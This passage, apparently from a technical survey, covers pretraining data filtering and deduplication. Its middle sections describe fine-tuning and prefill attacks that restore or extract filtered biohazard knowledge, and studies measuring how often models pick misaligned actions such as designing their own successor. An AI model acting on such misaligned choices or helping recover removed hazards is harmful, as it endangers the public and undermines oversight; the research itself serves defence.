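1. A blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, and the team kept 6,178 terms that occur mainly in such papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.
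2. A classifier. A small language model, ModernBERT, scores the remaining documents, and the pipeline drops those above a threshold.

Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document that the blocklist flags.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final phase, on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions. The filtered runs repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests below. The second test presents the four options separately and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

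| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but still well above chance when the options were shown. Test-taking skill may explain some of that advantage, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio. The team had already removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

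The general scores show no clear loss, though a small one could go undetected. Each score is an average of four tests. On one of these, which involves predicting the last word of a story passage, the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1% under one of the filters. Removing virology papers can hardly explain that gain, so scores from single training runs evidently vary by several points for other reasons.

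The filter doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the target topics. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts this way. No defense they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. A company that hosts its own model could make use of the model's ability to answer from supplied facts by giving only trusted users access to a database of what the filter removed.

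### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the target topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the post-training safeguards, but did not restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

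Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of this size costs less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how well a cheaper collection of text would work.

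Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, especially in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

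### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A page about hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* once. A document filter has to keep the whole page or drop it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label each token and exclude only the unwanted ones from the loss:

loss = −Σ_{t ∈ K} log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where K is the set of positions with permitted tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but never learns to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

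One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. To label the data, the researchers used a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into recognizable features. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with neighboring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering individual tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

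Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The 7,000-fold figure seems to be extrapolated, because it implies an unfiltered model trained with far less computing than their smallest. Under their training schedule, computing grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 as much as the largest. The method also directly manipulates loss on medical text, so the question tests are better evidence. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and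 not noticeably worse in other subjects.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently compared the two methods and tested two ways of suppressing medical knowledge further. The first, RMU, is a post-training method that steers the model's internal activity on medical text toward a random direction. The second, their own method DETER, interrupts pretraining every 50 steps for one step that raises the loss on some of the removed medical documents. They applied both on top of document filtering. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Its first three columns show the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, so a high number in the first column means the method worked, and a high number in either of the next two means collateral damage.

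| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | General web text | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering removed more medical knowledge here, but it damaged biology knowledge in about the same proportion. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the amount filtered at this size, so the table doesn't refute the earlier comparison, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the classifier and the threshold.

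The figures in the last column differ greatly from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can probably reach that point mostly by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers, long before it can answer questions about them. Their models were also much smaller. A claim that a filter withstands a given number of fine-tuning tokens therefore means little without the test used to define recovery.

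### Text about AI systems

Filtering can also target a model's behavior. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might learn to treat this as how an AI assistant acts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four versions of the *Deep Ignorance* corpus and models of the same size. The first version was unfiltered. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove hostile depictions of intelligent machines along with general discussion of AI, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two versions kept all the original text and added AI-written documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts badly in one version and well in the other.

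The test describes a situation to the model, such as designing its own successor, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one. The added documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles. The team wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
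|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned behavior far more than filtering alone, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Adding the examples only near the end of training achieved most of the benefit.

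Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the unfiltered model only weakly preferred the aligned option, and the bad examples only removed that preference. The comparison between filtering and adding documents is also uneven, because the blocklist removed neutral text as well as hostile text, while the added documents showed an AI system weighing the same sort of options as those in the test. The textbook questions rule out memorized answers, but a model could still have learned the general rule that an AI system in such a story picks the safe option. It might not act that way while carrying out a long task, and these models were too weak to test this.

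When the team added the good examples throughout training, the average over seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%, and the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Filtering alone lowered the average by one point. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### When removing toxic text backfires

Models trained without toxic text tend to be worse at recognizing it, which could make them harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% and trained each model twice.

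Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A common theory holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity and that a network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i by

E_i = max_{j ≠ i} |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a tiny test network, a concept with few training examples overlapped strongly with others, and the overlap shrank as its examples increased. If toxicity overlaps with harmless concepts, suppressing it damages them too. In the language models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity did detect toxicity slightly better after training on 4chan.

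The team then tried to make the models less toxic, using methods including steering and DPO. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it writes. DPO, a common post-training method, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts. The last column shows how well each model still predicts ordinary text, with lower numbers better.

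| Training text and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
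| C4 only, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it at first, but less toxic after treatment. When treatment reduced the two models' ordinary ability by similar amounts, the model with 4chan text was much less toxic after weak steering or DPO. With heavier steering, it was still less toxic on the first set of prompts but not on the second. Steering worked best at about 10% 4chan text. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that the best amount of toxic text is zero, but these are small models trained on little text, so the useful amount for a current model could be quite different.

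In reply, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. They reason that a model can't recite laboratory facts it never read, and those facts appear in only a small part of the corpus. Insults need no special knowledge, because the words occur throughout the corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. The results on AI text fit the hypothesis only partly, since filtering did reduce misaligned choices, though by less than adding good examples did.

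### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might not recognize questions about it, and so might fail to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. They suggest that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones to know when to refuse. After document filtering, however, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and forbid the other.

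Fine distinctions of this kind matter to a company that wants its model to help virologists. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for keeping hazardous text and labelling it. They further trained finished models on biology papers with a special marker before each hazardous sentence, then taught them to answer hazardous questions after the marker and refuse them without it. Users never get the marker. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79% to 18%, while the average on a set of ordinary subjects fell only from 80% to 74%. Teaching the same refusals without the marked answers cut that average to 48%, largely because the model refused harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 under the marker method.

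In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This supports their argument, but they did not compare their models with one pretrained on filtered text. Their method also leaves the knowledge in the weights and assumes that attackers cannot access them. It suits hosted models, but filtering is better for models whose weights the developer intends to publish.

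### Harmful answers from harmless text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that a model may work out harmful answers from entirely safe text. They invented a set of medical facts in which drugs, alone or in pairs, lead to good or bad outcomes. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure counts as harmful.

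They removed every harmful statement of this second kind, trained small models on the rest and taught them to refuse harmful requests. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model gave harmful answers 31% of the time. After some harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 43%. When they rewrote the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them, the two rates were 43% and 62%. The training data still stated which drugs cause which outcomes, and the safe examples had presumably taught the model to work out the drug from the outcome. Only removing every mention of a bad outcome brought the rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions then dropped from 73% to 54%.

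The experiment shows that a filter fails if it removes harmful phrasing but leaves the underlying facts. It is weaker evidence about filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which also remove the facts. Those filters share the drawback of the strictest version in this experiment, because the facts they remove often have harmless uses.

As a remedy, Li, Tang and colleagues propose Safety Reflection Pretraining, which inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. The model learns to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop after an "unsafe". In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 8% and 2% with no loss of accuracy. It also made models trained on real web text harder to attack, as long as the provider controlled fine-tuning and the format of the prompt. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with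 those controls and 79.5% without them. Li, Tang and colleagues therefore don't offer the method as protection for open-weight models, where the case for filtering is strongest.

### Counting a filter's errors

Every filter both misses harmful text and removes harmless text. For a corpus of N documents, of which a share x is harmful, a filter that removes harmful text with recall r and precision p gives

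harmful documents that survive = N x (1 − r)

harmless documents removed = N x r (1 − p) / p

The next table uses 100 million documents, 1% of them harmful, and three invented filters:

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Harmful documents that survive | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 12% | 20,000 | 7.2 million |
| Middling | 90% | 50% | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Lenient | 70% | 90% | 300,000 | 78,000 |

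At 1,200 tokens per document, the strict filter leaves 24 million harmful tokens and the lenient one leaves 360 million. The lenient filter's total is larger than the number of tokens used in the whole fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, though in pretraining these tokens would be scattered among 120 billion others.

The strict filter removes only 7% of the harmless documents overall, but its mistakes won't be spread evenly across subjects. If 10 million of the harmless documents concern biology or medicine and all the mistakes fall among them, the filter removes 72% of the harmless documents on those subjects.

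The strict row resembles a real filter, the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues. On labelled test documents, the blocklist had 98% recall and 44% to 58% precision. But over a third of those documents were on the target topics, a far higher share than on the web. In the pretraining corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.4% of documents, and the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, also flagged only 0.94% of the corpus. If the classifier was right, the blocklist's precision on web text was about 11%.

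Adding a second stage keeps more harmless text but lowers recall. The pipeline drops a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier flag it, so if the blocklist catches 98% of harmful documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, the pipeline catches 88%. O'Brien and colleagues limited this loss by setting the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 in their main experiments, so even a low score was enough to drop a document.

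Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to measure how labelling errors affect the finished model. Even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A low threshold for removing text partly made up for a poor classifier, because it removed nearly all the medical text and left enough of everything else for a large model to learn from. Performance on other subjects still suffered somewhat.

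### Side effects to test for

Filtering is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of neighboring subjects, so a developer who filters virology should test the model separately on general biology and medicine. The developer can also look for signs of this damage before training by sorting a sample of the removed documents by topic, source and dialect, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4's blocklist.

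Evaluations should test refusals with both dangerous questions and harmless ones that use the same vocabulary. They should also check wrong answers for hazardous information. When Lee and colleagues had models write free answers to WMDP-Bio questions, a model treated with RMU almost never refused and was wrong 91% of the time. Judges still found usable hazardous detail in 14% of its responses, which a low multiple-choice score would not have revealed.

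Removing toxic text from pretraining data may make the finished model worse at moderating a forum or spotting abuse aimed at its user, so developers should test those abilities separately. They should also measure toxicity after post-training, because the corpus that produces the less toxic base model can produce the more toxic finished model.

The tests should also match the way people will use the model. If it can search the web, the developer should test it with the removed facts in the prompt. If its weights will be public, the developer should fine-tune it on the removed material and record both how well it predicts that material and how many questions it can answer. All of these tests need an unfiltered model for comparison. A pair of small models would reveal large side effects, but several of these experiments found stronger effects in larger models, so finding no damage in the small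 models doesn't guarantee that the full-sized model will have none.

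## Removing duplicates

A filter evaluates each page separately, so it keeps every copy of a good page. Copies are common because newspapers print the same agency reports, shops fill one template with thousands of product names, and Common Crawl revisits the same addresses. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage about wedding ideas 61,036 times in C4, although C4's developers had already removed some duplicates.

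Developers deduplicate a corpus to avoid training on the same text many times and to make the model less likely to reproduce it. They have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies, whether to compare pages or passages, how much of the corpus to search and how many copies to keep.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

To find identical documents, a program runs each one through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical documents always get the same number, and different ones almost never do, so the program groups documents by number and keeps one from each group. The *Olmo 3* pipeline does this within each of its 104 crawls and then across all of them. The second pass removed 43% of the documents left by the first. But changing a single date gives a page a different number, so this method misses pages that are nearly identical. It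 also misses paragraphs repeated across otherwise different pages.

A suffix array finds repeated passages of any length. The program joins all the documents into one long string, lists every suffix (the text from some position to the end) and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, so comparing each one with its neighbor reveals every repeated passage. For the string "banana", the result is:

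| Sorted suffix | Starts at letter | Letters shared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | |
| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

The 3 in the last column means that "ana" occurs at letters 2 and 4. On a real corpus, developers set a minimum length so that they don't remove common phrases. Lee and colleagues chose 50 tokens. Passages of at least 50 tokens with an exact copy elsewhere made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles.

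### Near copies

C4 contains one advertisement for flights from Halifax to Basel and another for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. They differ only in the places, the dates and the number of flights a week. MinHash is the usual method for finding such pairs. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences and measures the similarity of two documents as

s = sequences in both / sequences in either

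One version of the cawl recipe might contain the line "simmer the lamb for two hours" and another "simmer the lamb for three hours". Each line contains four sequences of three consecutive words, and two of these appear in both lines. There are six different sequences, so s = 2/6, or one third.

Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long for billions of pages. MinHash instead uses a hash function to give each sequence a number that is effectively random, and keeps only the lowest number for each document. The next table does this with three invented hash functions:

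| Sequence | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simmer the lamb | both | 41 | 12 | 77 |
| the lamb for | both | 17 | 70 | 52 |
| lamb for two | first | 63 | 33 | 20 |
| for two hours | first | 29 | 58 | 64 |
| lamb for three | second | 8 | 91 | 39 |
| for three hours | second | 55 | 46 | 85 |
| **Lowest, first version** | | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| **Lowest, second version** | | 8 | 12 | 39 |

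The two versions agree on one of the three hash functions. In general, the chance that two documents agree on a hash function is s, because each of their sequences is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the documents agree only if that sequence is in both.

The program then groups the lowest numbers into b bands of r rows each and flags two documents if they agree on every row of at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability s^r and miss all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so

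chance of a flag = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) deduplicated the FineWeb corpus using five-word sequences and 112 hash functions, in 14 bands of 8 rows. With these settings, two documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 have a 1 − (1 − 0.75^8)^14, or 77%, chance of being flagged as duplicates. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20 rows.

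| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

Both settings use a similarity threshold of about 0.75. The larger setting separates copies from non-copies more sharply but uses 80 times as many hashes. Some pipelines use MinHash only to find candidate pairs, which they then compare directly.

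Changing a few words can bring a copy's similarity to the original below 0.75, because each changed word alters five sequences. If someone copies a 1,000-word page and changes 30 scattered words, the similarity falls to 0.74, and FineWeb's settings flag the pair about 73% of the time. With 60 changed words, the similarity falls to 0.54, and the settings flag the pair 9% of the time.

Published settings are worth recalculating. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes 20 bands of 450, which would miss four out of five pairs even at a similarity of 0.99. Penedo and colleagues describe the same setup as 450 bands of 20, surely the intended setting. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 40 bands of 20 have a 92.5% chance of flagging a pair with a similarity of 0.9, but the formula gives 99.4%.

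### Which copies survive

This example uses four pages. The first two are identical copies of the cawl recipe, one from the March crawl and one from the October crawl. The third is another site's copy of the recipe with a new introduction, and its similarity to the original is 0.75. The fourth is a page about hiking that has the same 60-word cookie notice as the recipe page. The third and fourth pages are both from the March crawl.

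| What the program compares | Where it looks | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pages, exactly | Within each crawl | All four pages |
| Whole pages, exactly | Across both crawls | One original recipe, the copy, the hiking page |
| Whole pages, by MinHash | Within each crawl | The October recipe, the hiking page and probably one of the two March recipes |
| Whole pages, by MinHash | Across both crawls | The hiking page and probably one recipe |
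| Passages of 50 tokens or more | Across both crawls | One recipe, one cookie notice, the copier's introduction, the text about hiking |

Comparing passages removes the most repetition but can leave fragments, such as a recipe's introduction without the recipe. Comparing whole pages leaves in text that otherwise different pages share, such as cookie notices. With a loose similarity threshold, it can also delete pages that share a template but state different facts. For example, Lee and colleagues' program matched two Wikipedia articles about different awards for television actors.

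Chains of matches add to this risk. FineWeb's pipeline groups pages A and B together if both match page C, even if A and B don't match each other, and keeps only one page from each group. The largest group that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 members.

Which copy of a duplicated page is kept also affects the dataset. FineWeb's pipeline chooses one at random. The Japanese corpus's developers kept the most recently crawled copy, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained. Keeping the newest copy favors current versions of pages, but the pages left from older crawls are mostly ones that nobody copied and that later crawls didn't find again.

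### Recitation and privacy

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4, on C4 without near copies, and on C4 without repeated passages. They had each model generate 100,000 samples with no prompt and measured the share of tokens in 50-token passages copied from the training text. The share was 1.93% for the original corpus, 0.19% without near copies and 0.14% without repeated passages. The two models trained on less text predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original corpus, and sometimes better.

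Deduplication also made test results more reliable. About 4.6% of C4's validation documents, which developers hold back to test a model, had a near copy in the training text. A model can do well on such documents by memorizing the copies.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied how duplicates in training data affect attacks that try to recover private text by generating large amounts of text from a model. They counted how often 100-character passages occurred in the training text and how often the models reproduced them. The models generated a passage that occurred 10 times about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, whereas a model that reproduced passages in proportion to their frequency would have generated it 10 times as often.

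These counts come from naturally repeated text, which may also be more formulaic and so easier to reproduce. Exact counts also understate how often a passage appeared in a model's training data, because they miss near copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the Pile, an older open corpus, a tenth of the passages with 32 exact copies have more than 32 further near copies. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models built to avoid these problems. Researchers inserted chosen passages into the training text of some models but not into that of otherwise matching ones.

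Comparing two of Lee and colleagues' models gives stronger evidence that repeated text in the training data causes recitation. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each model. They recovered 1,427,212 different 400-character passages of training text from the model trained on ordinary C4, compared with 68,090 from the one trained without repeated passages.

An attacker must also work out which parts of the output are real training text. The three methods that Kandpal and colleagues tested did little better than chance on passages that occurred only once in training. After deduplication, two of the three became much less accurate overall, but the best one hardly changed. The deduplicated model leaks far less training text, but an attacker using the best method can still recognize much of what it leaks.

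### The most harmful number of repeats

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted new text about as well as a model half its size.

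The damage was greatest at intermediate repeat counts. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny subset thousands of times did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the subset is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough that memorizing it uses much of the model's capacity.

Repetition did the most damage to the models' ability to copy from their own input. The researchers tested this by giving the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, which should be easy to predict after the first time. With only 3% of training tokens repeated, at the worst repeat count, models did as badly on this test as normal models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%. The researchers link the copying problem to damage in induction heads, parts of the network that find an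 earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A model with this damage would presumably be worse at using names and facts from its prompt.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They gave each model training text in proportion to its size, instead of the same 100 billion tokens, and kept the repeated share at 10%. At the worst repeat count, loss on new text was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. Because loss falls slowly as computing increases, even a small rise in loss can offset a lot of computing. The largest model did no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the computing.

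The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest, roughly following

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model the formula gives about 8 repeats, but that is twenty times the size of any model they trained. At around 60 billion parameters it gives less than one repeat, which makes no sense, so it can't hold at the scale of current models. The 67% is also uncertain, because it relies on a curve with three free parameters fitted to six runs. The existence of a peak is better supported, since both studies found one.

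### One crawl or all of them

Lee and colleagues concluded that deduplication had "no observed disadvantages", but said they had not looked for negative consequences. Their C4 data also came from a single crawl. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 crawls, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Running MinHash across all the crawls, starting with the newest, left 4 trillion tokens, while running it separately within each crawl left 20 trillion. They then trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version.

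The model trained on the globally deduplicated text was hardly better than one trained on text with no deduplication. Deduplicating within each crawl produced a clearly better model, about as good as one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong open corpus at the time. Four lighter methods of deduplicating across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, also made the models worse.

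To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from 2013, which was one of the last to be globally deduplicated and had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on 171 billion tokens of the removed text, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages than the removed text.

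A good page often stays online for years, so many crawls collect it, while junk is more likely to turn up once. Suppose 100 good pages remain online through 20 crawls, and each crawl also finds 50 junk pages that soon vanish:

| Deduplication | Good pages kept | Junk pages kept | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each crawl | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Across all crawls | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

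Penedo and colleagues propose that deduplication helps mainly by removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies. Removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100 pages can do harm, because good pages lose the extra weight in the training data that they had gained by staying online.

The test couldn't fully measure the harm from keeping those copies, because it used a sample of 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20 trillion. A page present in all 96 crawls would appear in that sample fewer than twice on average, while training on the whole corpus would include it 96 times. The result is good evidence that global deduplication made the mix of pages worse, but weak evidence that keeping 96 copies of a page is harmless.

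In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They drew 138 billion tokens in four ways from DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU.

| How they drew the sample | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
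| One copy of every document, then at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| At random, but with all copies of a chosen document | 34.1 | 25.1 |

The first three samples contain few or no repeats, so they differ mainly in which documents they include. Documents with many copies produced better models, which supports the explanation for FineWeb. The last sample kept the repeats and produced far worse models than the others. A high number of copies is a sign of a good document, but training on all the copies is harmful.

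The size of the first effect is uncertain. With another team's deduplicated version of the same corpus, the score on the 22 tasks was 43.6 instead of 41.7, much closer to the random sample's score. The corpus had passed a strict quality classifier, so the result doesn't mean that heavily copied spam is worth keeping.

Developers can remove duplicates and still use the number of copies to decide how often to train on a document. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each language across all crawls but recorded how many copies each document had. They then repeated some documents based on those counts, which helped even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

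### Repeating good text on purpose

Strict filtering and deduplication can leave less text than a developer wants to train on. The developer can then either repeat the best text or add worse text. DCLM-baseline is the 10% of a looser collection that a quality classifier ranked highest. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over a portion of it with one pass over ten times as much text from the looser collection. At first, ten passes did worse. They then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's weights toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. Ten passes then gave the better model at every scale they tried.

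Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens in total. These are average scores on the 22 tasks:

| Passes over the text | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

New text of the same quality still works better than repeated text. Doubling the weight decay recovered about half of the performance lost by training on the same text ten times. Fang and colleagues expect that if text became much scarcer than computing power, a few passes over the looser collection would work better than very many passes over the stricter one.

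This is compatible with the harm that Hernandez and colleagues measured. Ten passes over a corpus of 25 billion tokens spread the repetition evenly over a large amount of text, while the worst cases in those earlier experiments repeated a small subset a hundred times or more.

### Copies in meaning

A translation shares almost no word sequences with its original, so neither MinHash nor a suffix array will match the two. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that translations and paraphrases act more like copies as models improve. They translated 1,000 English web documents into Chinese, French and German. For a range of models, they then calculated each text's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the weights. The gradients for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents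 in weaker models, but were consistently more alike in stronger ones.

Large corpora also contain more such near-equivalents than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues turned 192 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu into embeddings and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbor. As they added documents, the distance shrank at a steady rate up to about a million documents and much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of AI-written text, it began shrinking faster at about a tenth of the size.

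They summarize the effect as an effective number of documents,

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ (n − 1) / K)

where n is the number of documents in training, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the gradients are for texts with the same meaning. With a million documents and a million possible meanings, a weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the benefit of about 909,000 independent documents. A strong model with ρ = 0.9 gets the benefit of about 526,000 from the same corpus.

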